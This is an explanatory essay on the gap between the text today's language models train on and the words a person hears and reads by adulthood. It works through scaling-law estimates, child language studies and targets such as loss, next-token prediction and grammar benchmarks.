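# How large would a language model have to be to learn from a human lifetime of words?

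## The question and the ideas it rests on

A large language model is a computer program that learns to produce text by predicting what comes next in an enormous collection of documents. The largest models now learn from tens of trillions of words, according to the research group Epoch AI. The Chinese developer DeepSeek says it trained its V4-Pro model on more than 32 trillion tokens, or word pieces. People learn from far fewer words. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or roughly 200 million words by adulthood. By these figures, V4-Pro was trained on more than a hundred thousand times as much language as an adult has heard and read.

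Making language models larger might narrow that gap. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models across a wide range of sizes and found that larger ones needed less text to reach a given level of performance. The human brain has roughly 100 trillion connections between its cells, which makes it much bigger than the models whose sizes developers have published. So perhaps people learn from relatively few words because their brains are big, and a big enough language model would do the same. How big would it have to be, and would any size be enough?

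### Tokens, parameters and loss

Before a model can use a text, software splits it into tokens, which are common words and fragments of rarer ones. The 16.2 billion words that Kaplan and colleagues collected came to 22.9 billion tokens, or about 0.7 words per token. The usual rule of thumb for English is 0.75.

The parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the network, and their count, written N, is the model's size. Kaplan and colleagues trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion, although only 49 billion of them are active at a time.

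Training starts with the parameters at random values. The network receives a batch of text and, at every position, assigns a probability to each token that might come next. The training procedure then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the real next token more probable. In a standard run, Kaplan and colleagues repeated this process 250,000 times with about half a million tokens in each batch, for a total of 131 billion tokens. Their training text held only about 22 billion, so the model made nearly six full passes through it, called epochs. Because of this repetition, the number of tokens a model processes can be several times its number of unique tokens, which counts repeated text only once.

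Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. For a single token, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the token that came next, measured in nats. The loss is 0.69 nats if that probability was one half and 4.6 nats if it was one in a hundred. Researchers average the loss over a long stretch of text kept out of training. A model that gave equal probability to all 50,257 tokens in Kaplan and colleagues' vocabulary would average 10.8 nats. An average of 3.0 nats corresponds to giving the right token about one chance in twenty. No model can average zero, because people's next words are not entirely predictable.

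A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to the losses from many training runs and then use to predict the losses of runs that nobody has made. In the fit by Kaplan and colleagues, each doubling of the number of parameters multiplies the loss by about 0.95 when text is plentiful. That pattern held over a millionfold range of model sizes, but estimating the size of a model that learns from a human lifetime of words means extending the curve far past the last measured point.

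### Three statements about size and data

A small example shows what size does to the need for text. Kaplan and colleagues joined the effects of size and data in a single formula. With the constants from their separate fits for each, it is

L = [(8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.8 + 5.4 × 10¹³ / D]^0.095

where L is the loss in nats, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the dataset. (D counts unique text here. The model may go over it several times, and training stops when the loss on unseen text stops falling.) The N term shrinks as the model grows, the D term shrinks as the dataset grows, and the loss depends on their sum.

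The formula predicts that a model with 100 million parameters needs about 1.1 billion tokens of text to reach a loss of 3.0, while a model with 1 billion parameters needs about 560 million. This tenfold increase in size roughly halves the text needed, but further growth helps much less. Even an infinitely large model, for which the N term vanishes, would need about 510 million tokens.

So **a larger model needs fewer tokens to reach a fixed loss**. People often confuse this with two other true statements that seem to imply the opposite.

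**A larger model needs more tokens to use its full capacity.** With unlimited text, the small model in the example would level off at a loss of 2.83 and the large one at 2.38. To come within 2 percent of its own limit, the small model needs about 4 billion tokens and the large one about 26 billion. Kaplan and colleagues give the general rule that a model eight times larger needs roughly five times the data to avoid a penalty in performance. The large model still learns more from the same text. On 4 billion tokens it reaches a loss of 2.59, against 2.89 for the small one.

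**A compute-optimal larger model is trained on more tokens.** Developers usually start with a compute budget, which they can use for a bigger model or more text. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. The compute-optimal split between model size and text gives the lowest loss for the budget, and both increase as the budget grows. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that ten times the computation calls for a model about 5.4 times as large and 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, the field revised that advice in favor of considerably more text, a result known as Chinchilla scaling. Under either version, developers train the bigger model on more text because they want a lower loss than the smaller model reached.

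This is why the amount of text used to train today's largest models is weak evidence about how little text a large model needs. Their developers had plenty of text and wanted the best model for the money. Many deliberately train on more than the compute-optimal amount, because a smaller model trained on more text is cheaper to run. Hardly anyone has tried to minimize training text at that scale. The puzzle about human learning concerns only the fixed-loss statement, which is that a larger model needs less text to reach the same loss, and that statement doesn't specify how much less.

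### What people conclude from the gap

The answer matters in practice because a model that could learn more from the same text would be very useful. Epoch AI finds that the datasets used to train language models grow 3.7-fold a year, and that the largest public collections are only about ten times bigger than what the largest models already use. At that rate, training datasets would outgrow those collections in less than two years.

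The larger argument is about what the gap implies for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn and do the range of things people can. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks that a far better learning algorithm exists and that nobody has found it yet. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that the design for a human brain has to fit in a rather small genome, and that people invented farming, computers and rockets without any change to that design. He infers that the brain has a fairly simple core of intelligence that language models lack. He guesses that human-level AI will need about one consumer gaming GPU, the graphics chip in a home computer, even for training from scratch. If so, governments that monitor giant data centers would miss most of the people able to build it, and Byrnes expects there to be tens of thousands of them.

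Byrnes has said that he bases this view mainly on how much computation the brain seems to perform, though readers tend to think it rests on the data gap. He gives less weight to human sample efficiency (how little data a learner needs to reach a given level). Explaining the gap by size would therefore weaken his case but leave its main support in place.

Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, also believes that current methods lack something fundamental, and concludes that AGI is far away, with less than a one in a thousand chance of arriving before the end of 2032. Bouchard's main example is AlphaStar, DeepMind's AI system, which played the strategy game StarCraft II at a top level after 60,000 years' worth of games against itself. A professional who had played sixteen hours a day from birth to the age of 35 would have 23 years of practice, so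 by this reckoning people learn the game more than 2,500 times faster. Bouchard argues that more data cannot make up the difference where the data does not exist. Recordings of psychotherapy are scarce because the sessions are private, and in a job that keeps changing, old examples go out of date. Data efficiency is also just one of six problems listed in Bouchard's *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, so a model large enough to learn from a lifetime of words could still fail on the other five, which include continual learning and reliability.

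Others think that much of the gap comes from model size and unfair comparison. The fullest case for this is an essay on the forum LessWrong, to which Byrnes replied at length. It uses DeepMind's technical description of AlphaStar to estimate about 13,300 years of self-play, which would reduce Bouchard's multiple to under 600. More importantly, the human player has already spent years learning about objects, space and cause, while the network starts from random numbers. The essay cites an experiment by Dubey and colleagues, who altered a simple video game so that its objects no longer looked like what they were and players could not rely on their prior knowledge. Their time to finish rose from under two minutes to more than twenty.

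Model size may help explain why self-driving systems need millions or billions of miles of practice when a teenager needs a few dozen hours. The computer in a Tesla has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for perhaps 32 billion parameters, which is thousands of times fewer than the brain's connections. If driving follows a scaling law like the one for text, a network that small needs extra miles to make up for its size. Byrnes answered that the brain still does better when the data is equal. He wrote that no general-purpose algorithm today could spend the equivalent of eighteen years in virtual worlds, videos and books, then learn to drive like a person with thirty hours of practice in a car. The essay's author gave about a 60 percent chance that an existing game-playing method, greatly enlarged and given around two years of varied driving experience, could match a human driver. That is far more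 practice than thirty hours, and neither of them could point to an experiment that had tested the forecast.

Patel doubts the size explanation for a different reason. He takes a model trained on a compute-optimal amount of text and calculates how much the text could be reduced, at the same loss, if the model had infinitely many parameters. Using the constants of the 2022 Chinchilla formula, he finds a reduction of only about tenfold. He estimates that people are thousands to millions of times more efficient than the models, so he concludes that they must be on a different scaling curve.

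The writer Gwern proposes how size could still matter a great deal. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), he suggests that brains are extremely large networks that learn from small, varied datasets by making unusually big adjustments at each step, and that artificial networks trained this way might generalize as people do. He calls the idea "unlikely". But Patel's argument assumes ordinary training, which is what the published scaling laws describe, and a different training method could have a different curve.

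The required size depends on how many words a person encounters while growing up and, very strongly, on the loss the model must reach. Given both, the scaling laws give the number of parameters the model would need, if any number would be enough. Experiments that train large models on little text provide one check on the result, and the size of the brain provides another. The number of parameters also determines what such a model would cost.

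## Counting the words a person learns from

Nobody has recorded everything a person hears and reads between birth and adulthood, so researchers record small children for a few hours or days at a time and extrapolate to other years and other people. Estimates for a 20-year-old range from about 30 million to about 400 million words. Much of that range reflects real differences among people, since some children hear ten times as much talk as others.

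### From a day of talk to twenty years

Gilkerson, Richards and colleagues (2017), in *Mapping the early language environment using all-day recordings and automated analysis*, studied 329 English-speaking children between 2 months and 4 years old. Families made a day-long recording about once a month, and software analyzed the sound. The final set contained 3,213 recordings of 12 hours each.

The BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on a child-sized amount of text, bases its word limit on this study. In *Call for Papers*, Warstadt, Choshen and colleagues (2023) cite it for a rate of 2 to 7 million words a year. Twelve years at that rate gives 24 to 84 million words, and they set the limit at 100 million. In *Bigger is not always better*, Wilcox, Hu and colleagues (2025) likewise put an American child's total at under 100 million words by the start of adolescence. But the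 twelve-year calculation applies a toddler's yearly rate up to age 12, so it leaves out any words that school and reading add.

*Cognitive Science in the era of Artificial Intelligence* (Dupoux, 2018) compared four smaller studies from several countries. The group averages ranged from 3.3 million words a year in poorer urban families to 18 million in well-off American families. Individual families ranged from under half a million to almost 26 million. The total also depends on whether overheard speech counts. One Dutch child heard about 9.3 million words a year, only 1.4 million of them spoken to the child. To compare the studies, Dupoux had to convert between hours, utterances and words, assuming for instance that a word lasts 0.4 seconds. He warns that these conversions may be wrong.

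Michael Frank, a cognitive scientist at Stanford University, has set upper and lower bounds that cover most of these families. For the upper bound in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (2023), he assumes a million words of speech a month, which makes 60 million by age 5 and 240 million by age 20. He then adds 150 million words for someone who reads two or three books of about 100,000 words a week, or roughly 10 million words a year, for fifteen years. The total is 390 million, which Frank rounds to 400 million. His lower bound is 100,000 words a month with no reading, which makes 6 million by age 5 and roughly 30 million by age 20.

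Frank's more recent paper, *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026), uses a rate between the two. He estimates that children hear about 1,537 words an hour, or 561,000 a month. At that rate, a person would hear 121 million words in eighteen years, not counting anything they read.

Patel's figure of 200 million words by adulthood, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, falls inside Frank's bounds, but reaching it at 2,000 words an hour would take 100,000 hours, or more than fifteen hours a day for eighteen years. *Cross-situational learning of large lexicons with finite memory* (2018) has one case of 1,800 words an hour for twelve hours a day, which gives 142 million words over the same eighteen years, and a more cautious case of 600 words an hour for eight hours a day, which gives 32 million.

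Another common figure is 350 million words by college age. Levy and colleagues (2012) gave it as an upper limit, writing "no more than 350 million". They wanted to show that certain four-word phrases were too rare for readers to have learned them from experience, so a high limit was the safe choice. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (Houghton, Zhou and Pluth, 2026) credits them for the figure but gives it as the approximate experience of an average college-aged person.

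They support the ceiling with three extrapolations to age 20:

- Recordings of one American child between 9 and 24 months old held just under 10 million words, which they extend to about 300 million. Sixteen months at that pace would make only 150 million in twenty years, so the larger figure also needs the unrecorded hours to have been about as talkative as the recorded ones.
- A 4-year-old in a professional family has heard about 50 million words, by an earlier estimate. That extends to 250 million.
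- University students speak about 16,000 words a day. If people hear three times as many as they say, twenty years comes to 350 million, which Levy and colleagues round down to about 300 million. The threefold multiple is an assumption.

None of the three includes reading, so someone who grew up around talkative people and read a lot of books could exceed 350 million words. For an average person, the figure is probably too high.

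### The budget in tokens

At the usual 0.75 words per token, Frank's upper bound of 400 million words is about 530 million tokens, Patel's figure of 200 million words is about 270 million tokens, and the BabyLM limit is about 130 million tokens.

Everyday speech may take more tokens per word than this rule suggests. In his 2026 experiments, Frank used transcripts of conversations with young children that contain 24 million words and about 47 million tokens, or nearly two tokens per word. Punctuation and pieces of words also count as tokens. At that rate, 400 million words would be almost 800 million tokens.

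A reasonable budget is therefore **100 million to 1 billion tokens** (10⁸ to 10⁹). The bottom of the range fits a 12-year-old from a talkative home, and the top covers an adult who reads constantly. Someone at Frank's lower bound would fall below the range, with about 40 million tokens by age 20. Frank points out that even a child who hears very little language can learn the rules of a new board game at school, so a strict test of whether a model can match human learning would use the smaller number. The range leans toward well-read adults because people usually compare language models with them.

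Developers of open models, whose parameters anyone can download, often publish how much text they used. Meta trained Llama 3 on as many as 15 trillion tokens, as Wilcox and colleagues note, and later trained Llama 4 Scout on about 40 trillion. Alibaba used 36 trillion for Qwen 3, and DeepSeek used more than 32 trillion for V4-Pro. The training sets of recent open models are **about 15,000 to 400,000 times as large as a person's budget** of 100 million to a billion words. The low end compares Llama 3 with a billion words, and the high end compares Llama 4 Scout with 100 million. For V4-Pro alone, the range is 32,000 to 320,000.

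### Why the quoted gaps differ so much

Published comparisons put the gap at between a thousandfold and a millionfold. They are based on mostly the same facts but use different people and models. In an interview with Stanford Engineering, for example, Frank compared the 15 million words that a 16-month-old has probably heard with the 500 billion used to train GPT-3, a 2020 model from OpenAI. The table lists this comparison with others. Each ratio divides tokens by words, as is usual, which overstates the gap by about a third.

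| Person | Words | Model | Training tokens | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-read 20-year-old, Frank's upper bound | 400 million | GPT-3 | 500 billion | 1,250 |
| 16-month-old, Stanford Engineering interview | 15 million | GPT-3 | 500 billion | 33,000 |
| Child at the start of adolescence, Wilcox and colleagues | 100 million | Llama 3 | 15 trillion | 150,000 |
| 5-year-old, Frank's lower bound | 6 million | V4-Pro | 32 trillion | 5 million |

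Patel describes the gap as close to a millionfold. If a person learns from 200 million words, a gap that large would require a training set of nearly 200 trillion tokens. That is at the high end of his guess for the largest models and several times what any of these open developers report.

The comparison between a model and a person depends most on which model is chosen. Llama 4 Scout came out five years after GPT-3, and its training set is 80 times as large because developers had more text and more computing power. The number of words a person learns from did not fall in that time.

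Frank's upper bound grows almost sevenfold between ages 5 and 20, and the right age to use depends on the skill in question. He told *MIT Technology Review* that toddlers start producing sentences after hearing about 10 to 30 million words (Wilkins, 2026, *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models*). That is a sensible amount for a model that only has to form sentences, but far too little for one that has to match a university graduate, who has learned from many more words. Reading has a smaller effect than age, raising the upper bound at age 20 by about 60 percent.

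Word counts for both people and models can include repeats. Human counts include every rereading of the same bedtime story, and Gwern notes in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* that children will watch the same video hundreds of times. The number of unique tokens in a childhood must therefore be lower than the total, but none of these studies measured it. In Frank's 2026 experiments, each model made 20 passes through its training text, so the largest runs processed about 940 million tokens from 47 million unique ones.

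Researchers disagree about whether those extra passes should count against a model. The BabyLM organizers allow contestants as many as they like. Warstadt and colleagues give the practical reason that models trained on so little text usually need several passes to do their best, and add that people can also keep learning from their memories of what they have heard. Byrnes doubts that replaying a memory is like making another pass through the text. He argues that people pay little attention to their surroundings while replaying a memory, so the replay takes the place of new experience. He accepts that repetition is useful when text is scarce but thinks it has little bearing on a comparison with people. For estimating a model's size, it makes sense to apply the budget to unique tokens, since extra passes take more computation but no new text.

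### Words that count for more later

A single total also gives a person's first million words the same weight as their last. Frank's 2026 study gives a reason to think that children learn more from an hour of speech as they get older. He used parents' reports of which words 1,841 children could say at various ages between 8 and 36 months, in English, Norwegian and Japanese. He fitted a formula in which the odds that a child says a given word are proportional to the child's age raised to some power. If an hour of speech taught a child the same amount at every age, the power would be 1, and doubling the age would double the odds. The fitted powers were between 10.6 and 13.3, so doubling the age multiplied the odds by more than a thousand.

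A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler can learn "ibex" from a few mentions on a trip to the zoo. Frank found that small language models did not speed up in this way, even when he trained them on speech from children's homes. Each time the training data grew by the same factor, the reducible loss fell by the same percentage.

Children's memory and processing speed also improve over these years, so the study doesn't show how much of the acceleration comes from the language they already know. The reports also stop at age 3. If the pattern continues at all, comparing models with toddlers understates how efficiently older children learn, and dividing one lifetime total by another hides the difference.

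### Whether to count what people see

People also learn from much more than words. Comparing a model's tokens with a person's may be misleading, Houghton and colleagues caution, because people meet language in a rich context and a text model has only the text. A child who hears "cup" can usually see one. (Models have an advantage too. Wilcox and colleagues point out that a child has to find the words in a continuous stream of sound, while a model receives text already divided into units.)

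Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the best-known estimate of a child's sensory data in slides for a 2024 talk at Harvard. He multiplied 2 million optic nerve fibers by 10 bytes a second each and by the 16,000 hours a child is awake in the first four years, which gives about 1.15 petabytes. A training set of 10 trillion tokens takes up 20 terabytes at 2 bytes per token. By this estimate, a 4-year-old has received about 57 times as much data through the eyes as a large language model receives in training.

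A correction from 2026 keeps LeCun's method but changes most of the numbers and extends the estimate to age 12:

1. Each fiber carries about 10 *bits* a second, or one eighth of LeCun's figure. This rate comes from Koch and colleagues, who measured signals from guinea pig retinas in 2006 and estimated that a human eye, with about a million fibers, sends about 10 million bits a second.
2. The two eyes see nearly the same scene, so the second adds perhaps 20 percent. Together they send about 12 million bits a second.
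3. By age 12, a child has been awake for about 200 million seconds and has received 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits, or about 300 terabytes.
4. A large training set now holds 40 trillion tokens. At about four characters per token and one bit of information per character, that makes 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits.

Dividing the third result by the fourth gives 15, so the 12-year-old has still taken in about 15 times as much information by eye as the text contains. LeCun's original inputs would give a ratio of about 170 at the same age. The ratio drops to about 4 if each token counts as the 16 bits it occupies in storage.

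At 4 bits per token, 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits is equivalent to 600 trillion tokens, which would raise the human budget by a factor of 600,000 or more. If this figure is taken literally, people receive more data than language models do, and there is no human data shortage for a larger model to make up for.

Gwern objects that the raw rate means very little, because most of what people see is predictable. Someone looking at a computer screen has almost the same view from one second to the next. Koch and colleagues' figure accounts for compression inside the retina, but not for hours of seeing nearly the same thing. Gwern notes that software can usually represent an image with a few hundred or a thousand tokens, and that fairly small models learn to handle images well.

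That suggests a different calculation, in which a child takes in one new image per second and each is worth 300 tokens. Over 200 million waking seconds, the total is 60 billion tokens, or a ten-thousandth of the figure from counting bits. Patel also estimates tens to hundreds of billions of tokens for all the senses from birth to adulthood. The largest of these text collections would be about 700 times as big as a budget of 60 billion. However, one image per second is an arbitrary choice, and nobody has shown how many tokens of text a second of sight is worth. Byrnes adds that a fair count would include the images that developers use to train their models, which these comparisons omit.

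### Learning without sight or hearing

Blind and deaf people provide a more direct test. If people needed large amounts of visual data to become intelligent, those blind from birth should be far behind everyone else, and Patel, Gwern and Byrnes all argue that they are not. Gwern says that blind and deaf people do much worse on language tasks, but that their fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) often remains normal. Byrnes says that people who are both deaf and blind are basically as competent as anyone else except where the missing sense is directly relevant. All three treat this as common knowledge and cite no studies.

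The observation is good evidence against counting sight bit for bit. It doesn't prove that people learn from words alone, because blindness leaves much other data. Byrnes recalls that vision makes up more than 99 percent of what the senses send to the brain, though he says the method of counting is controversial. A guess in the 2026 correction is that hearing, touch, balance and the sense of body position together add about as much as sight, which would leave a blind child with about half the total. Even 1 percent of 600 trillion tokens would be 6 trillion, which is thousands of times the largest word budget. A deafblind child can still handle a cup, drop it and feel that it's wet. So people may still need *some* rich source of experience, and touch may be able to supply it when sight is missing.

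Patel argues that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language and still have fully general intelligence. Signed conversation is language too, so the largest loss is probably overheard speech. Dupoux assumed that a little under two thirds of the speech around a child is addressed to the child, but the share for the Dutch child was only 15 percent. Losing the rest would cut the total by between just over a third and 85 percent. Even an 85 percent cut is a roughly sevenfold reduction, which is less than the tenfold difference between Frank's bounds for hearing children, so the evidence from deaf people gives little reason to move the budget below his lower bound.

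The budget has to be in words because researchers fitted the scaling laws to text, and those laws have no term for sight or touch. A model limited to 10⁸ to 10⁹ tokens has a harder task than a child, since it must learn from text alone what a child can also learn by looking and touching. If sensory experience is worth even 60 billion tokens of text, a much smaller model would be enough to match a person.

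## Choosing what the model has to match

Learning as much as a person from a budget of 100 million to 1 billion tokens could mean reaching the loss of an existing capable model, doing as well as people on some test, or picking up a new skill from as few examples as a person needs. The required model size depends heavily on the target. Small models already predict text better than people do, and models trained on 100 million words come close to people at grammar, so a model doesn't need to be huge to match people on either test. Learning new skills is closer to what most people mean, but it is hard to measure. The later calculations use the loss of an existing model as the target because scaling laws predict loss.

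### The loss of an existing model

Loss matters as a proxy for ability, so it is a useful target only if two models with the same loss have roughly the same abilities, even when one is small and trained on a lot of text while the other is huge and trained on little.

The main evidence for this comes from *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, by Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024). They trained models with 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese. About every 43 billion tokens, they saved a copy of each model and gave it 12 tests, including trivia, reading comprehension, exam questions and math problems. When they plotted the scores against loss, the points for all three models fell on the same curve. They then trained 28 smaller models from scratch, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on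 33 billion to 500 billion tokens, and found the same pattern.

Small differences in loss can matter a great deal. On four of the tests, made up of exam questions and math problems in both languages, every model scored at about chance until its loss fell to about 2.2 nats, below which scores began to climb. The 28 smaller models stayed close to chance on all four. The 2.2 figure applies only to this mixture of text and this way of splitting it into tokens, since losses measured on different text are not directly comparable.

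The separately trained models in these experiments each saw at least 33 billion tokens, which is 33 times the upper estimate for a human lifetime. Du and colleagues also read losses and scores off the published graphs for LLaMA, a family of models from Meta, and nearly all the points again fell on a single curve. But the largest model, with 65 billion parameters, did worse than smaller models at the same loss during the first tenth of its training, when it had seen the least text for its size. The researchers suspect that smoothing in the original graphs caused the discrepancy, but they had no saved copies of the model to test. If the effect is real, a huge model trained on little text might be less able than its loss suggests.

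Such a model would also have to train on the same text many times, so its target has to be loss on unseen text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) describes models that kept improving on their 200 million training tokens while getting worse on text they had not seen. Weight decay, a training penalty that keeps parameters small and so limits memorization, reduces this problem, and larger models need more of it.

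But weight decay can make loss a less reliable guide to ability. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026), researchers trained five groups of models with different amounts of weight decay. They then fine-tuned the models (trained them further on a smaller set of examples) to solve reasoning problems step by step. Models with a lower loss usually did better afterward. In three of the five groups, though, a model with a lower loss did worse than one with a higher loss, and the amount of weight decay that gave the lowest loss did not always give the best results after fine-tuning.

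Earlier work by Liu and colleagues found that models with the same loss can perform differently after fine-tuning, depending on their size and how they were trained. Du and colleagues set this work aside because Liu's theory applies only to models near the lowest loss they could possibly reach, and today's models are far from that point. A very large model trained on many passes through a small dataset might be much closer to it, so the theory is harder to dismiss for such a model.

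In newer experiments with repeated text, lower loss has mostly gone with better performance on tasks. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) compares loss with performance on eight tasks, using models of 153 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The percentage of correct answers fluctuated from one saved copy of a model to the next, but a smoother score, based on how much probability the model gave to the correct text, was largely consistent with loss on which training settings were best. In *q0* (2026), researchers trained for the equivalent of up to 256 passes over the same text, and lower loss came with better results on three benchmarks. The connection can be weaker outside ordinary language. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) reports that, for models trained on chemical data, loss kept falling with more parameters and data while performance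 on practical tasks varied widely.

Loss therefore seems a good guide to ability among models trained in similar ways, and a rougher one when the training differs. None of these experiments compared a trillion-parameter model trained on a billion tokens with a small model that reached the same loss on trillions of tokens. Using loss as the target means assuming that two such models would be about equally capable.

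### Predicting text as well as a person

People are surprisingly bad at predicting the next token, so a person's loss would probably be an easy target for the model to match, though it might seem a fairer one. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction*, built an online game in which players guessed the next token of a passage from a web page, saw the right answer, and then guessed the one after it. Sixty players made 18,530 guesses and got 29 percent right. GPT-3 got 56 percent right on the same text, and GPT-Neo-125M, which has only 125 million parameters, beat every player.

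Practice made little difference. Seven people each made more than 500 guesses over about five hours and still got only 26 to 32 percent right. Some of the difficulty came from having to guess fragments of words as well as whole words. When the researchers counted only whole-word tokens, the gap between people and models narrowed considerably. That filter may also have helped people by removing many of the rare names that models can predict and people can't.

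A model's training loss depends on the probability it gives to the token that actually came next, so guessing the most likely token is not quite the same task. People can't write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens, so the researchers ran a second game to estimate them. Players saw a passage and two possible next tokens, one real and one proposed by GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 117 million parameters. They said how likely each was to be the real one.

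Comparisons between pairs of tokens are enough to calculate the probability a player gives the real one. Suppose there were only three tokens, and a player thought the real one was twice as likely as the second and four times as likely as the third. Those ratios imply a probability of 1 / (1 + ½ + ¼), or 57 percent, for the real token. With a full vocabulary, the sum in the denominator has about 50,000 terms, but most of them are tiny. The researchers estimated the sum from a sample of tokens to which GPT-2 small assigned high probability, correcting for how often the model generates each one.

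Fifty-four people made 1,640 comparisons, and their estimated loss was higher than GPT-2 small's. This result is less secure than the first. Players could choose only 11 levels of confidence, from 1 to 99 percent, and some found the scoring hard to understand. A person who expresses confidence badly will look like a bad predictor. The calculation also assumes that all players had the same probabilities in mind. On the other hand, the method tends to underestimate losses, so the players' true loss may be higher than the estimate.

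An older, often repeated estimate put people well ahead of GPT-3. It came from asking people to rate how human sentences looked, fitting a curve to the scores of weak language models, and extending that curve a long way. Shlegeris and colleagues reject it for that reason. They also cite a study by Goldstein and colleagues, in which the pooled guesses of 50 people about a podcast transcript were right 28 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for GPT-2.

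Matching people at prediction would not take much text or a large model. GPT-Neo-125M has a loss of about 3.4 nats on unseen passages from the Pile, a large mixed text collection. By the formula from Kaplan and colleagues, a model with 100 million parameters, smaller than those on many phones, could reach that loss with about 170 million tokens. This estimate is rough because the formula was fitted to a different text collection, but it is well below the amount of language a person hears and reads in a lifetime.

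Yet people wrote far more coherently than GPT-2 did. To write a sensible sentence, a person needs only one good continuation, but to get a low loss, a model must assign accurate probabilities to all the plausible ones, including which surname or product number a web page will mention next. Shlegeris and colleagues note that this can take more factual knowledge than a person could hold in memory. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that a model can beat people at this task and still be bad at planning. Oh and Linzen (2026) found that recent language models predict upcoming words so much better than human readers that they have become worse models of how people read.

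In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Gwern suggests that people are better at predicting the tokens that matter most. Average loss would barely reflect this. For example, a 500-token solution to a math problem might end in a one-token answer. If a model gives the right answer a probability of one in a hundred when it could have been nearly certain, its loss on that token rises by 4.6 nats, but its average loss over the passage rises by less than 0.01. Predicting commas slightly better could offset that increase. Any target based on loss has this weakness, including one set by the loss of a capable model.

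### Grammar after 100 million words

Tests of grammar depend less on obscure facts. The usual one is BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, which contains pairs of English sentences that differ slightly, such as "the dogs near the gate are barking" and "the dogs near the gate is barking." A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50 percent. People without special training choose between the same sentences to provide the human baseline.

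Entries in the BabyLM Challenge do very well on this test. For the first contest, in 2023, Wilcox and colleagues list a winner at 85 percent and a runner-up at 86. They describe the best entry as only a few percentage points behind people. Meta's Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters, scored 84.

Ordinary models use far more text to reach that level. In *Reading Without a Reader*, Saldaña Ulloa (2026) tested models from Pythia, a family that the research group EleutherAI released for scientific study. Each model had trained on about 300 billion tokens, more than 2,000 times the BabyLM limit, and the best scored 82 percent.

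| Model | Training text | BLiMP score |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 BabyLM winner, smaller track | 10 million words | 80% |
| 2023 BabyLM winner, main track | 100 million words | 85% |
| Pythia, 160 million parameters | 300 billion tokens | 74% |
| Pythia, 410 million parameters | 300 billion tokens | 81% |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion parameters | 300 billion tokens | 82% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 2 trillion tokens | 84% |

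The comparison somewhat favors the BabyLM models. The 2023 winner made hundreds of passes through its text, although most of the benefit came in the first 20. It also fills in missing words using the text on both sides, while Pythia and Llama use only the text that comes before. Still, a model clearly doesn't need trillions of tokens to learn good grammar.

Scores have not risen steadily since then, partly because the rules and tracks keep changing. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best English score in the 2026 multilingual track was 80.75 percent at the time of writing. The best Dutch and Chinese scores on similar tests were 81.7 and 78.6 percent. Models trained on this much text can also do poorly. Those in *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) scored close to chance on BLiMP, while the organizers' comparison model scored 72 percent.

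The contests give mixed evidence about size. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (Hu, Mueller and colleagues, 2024) reported a strong relationship between the computation used in training and average scores. But contestants could make as many passes through the text as they liked, and extra passes also use more computation, so the relationship may have had little to do with size. The organizers then capped the main track at the equivalent of ten passes through 100 million words. Under that cap, differences in computation should mostly reflect differences in size. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reported no strong relationship between computation and scores in either of the text-only tracks. No entry in the main track had a higher average score on the language tasks than the best of the organizers' own models, which had only about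 120 million parameters.

In *Qwenfant*, however, Edman and Fraser (2026) recommend training large models, and theirs led the multilingual track when they submitted it. They also trained it on text that a large language model had summarized and translated, so part of the improvement may come from a model that had been trained on vastly more than 100 million words. In any case, BabyLM entries generally have at most around a billion parameters, so the contests provide little evidence about models a thousand times larger.

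Grammar tests also leave out most of what a person learns, so a model can match people on them and still be far behind in understanding. The 2025 entries all scored below people on GLUE, a set of tests that includes deciding whether one sentence follows from another. On EWoK, which tests basic knowledge of the physical and social world, they did only slightly better than guessing. Askari and colleagues tested whether models notice when a speaker breaks the unspoken rules of conversation, for instance by giving an irrelevant answer. Models trained on 100 million words did much worse than children, though larger scale helped.

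### Learning one more skill

All these targets count the data a learner needs from scratch, but people usually notice the gap when someone who already knows a lot learns something new. The first amount of data determines total sample efficiency, while marginal sample efficiency measures only the additional data needed for one more skill. GPT-3 has poor total efficiency because it was trained on more than a thousand times as much text as a person could read in a lifetime. After that training, however, it could often do a new text task after seeing a few examples.

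The distinction changes which comparisons are fair. A twenty-year-old who learns a programming language from one textbook already has two decades of experience, so the right comparison is with a trained model given the same textbook. Skeptics reply that if all of a person's experience counts as training, the tests should cover everything the person learned from it, including walking and getting along with other people, and a text model would fail most of those tests.

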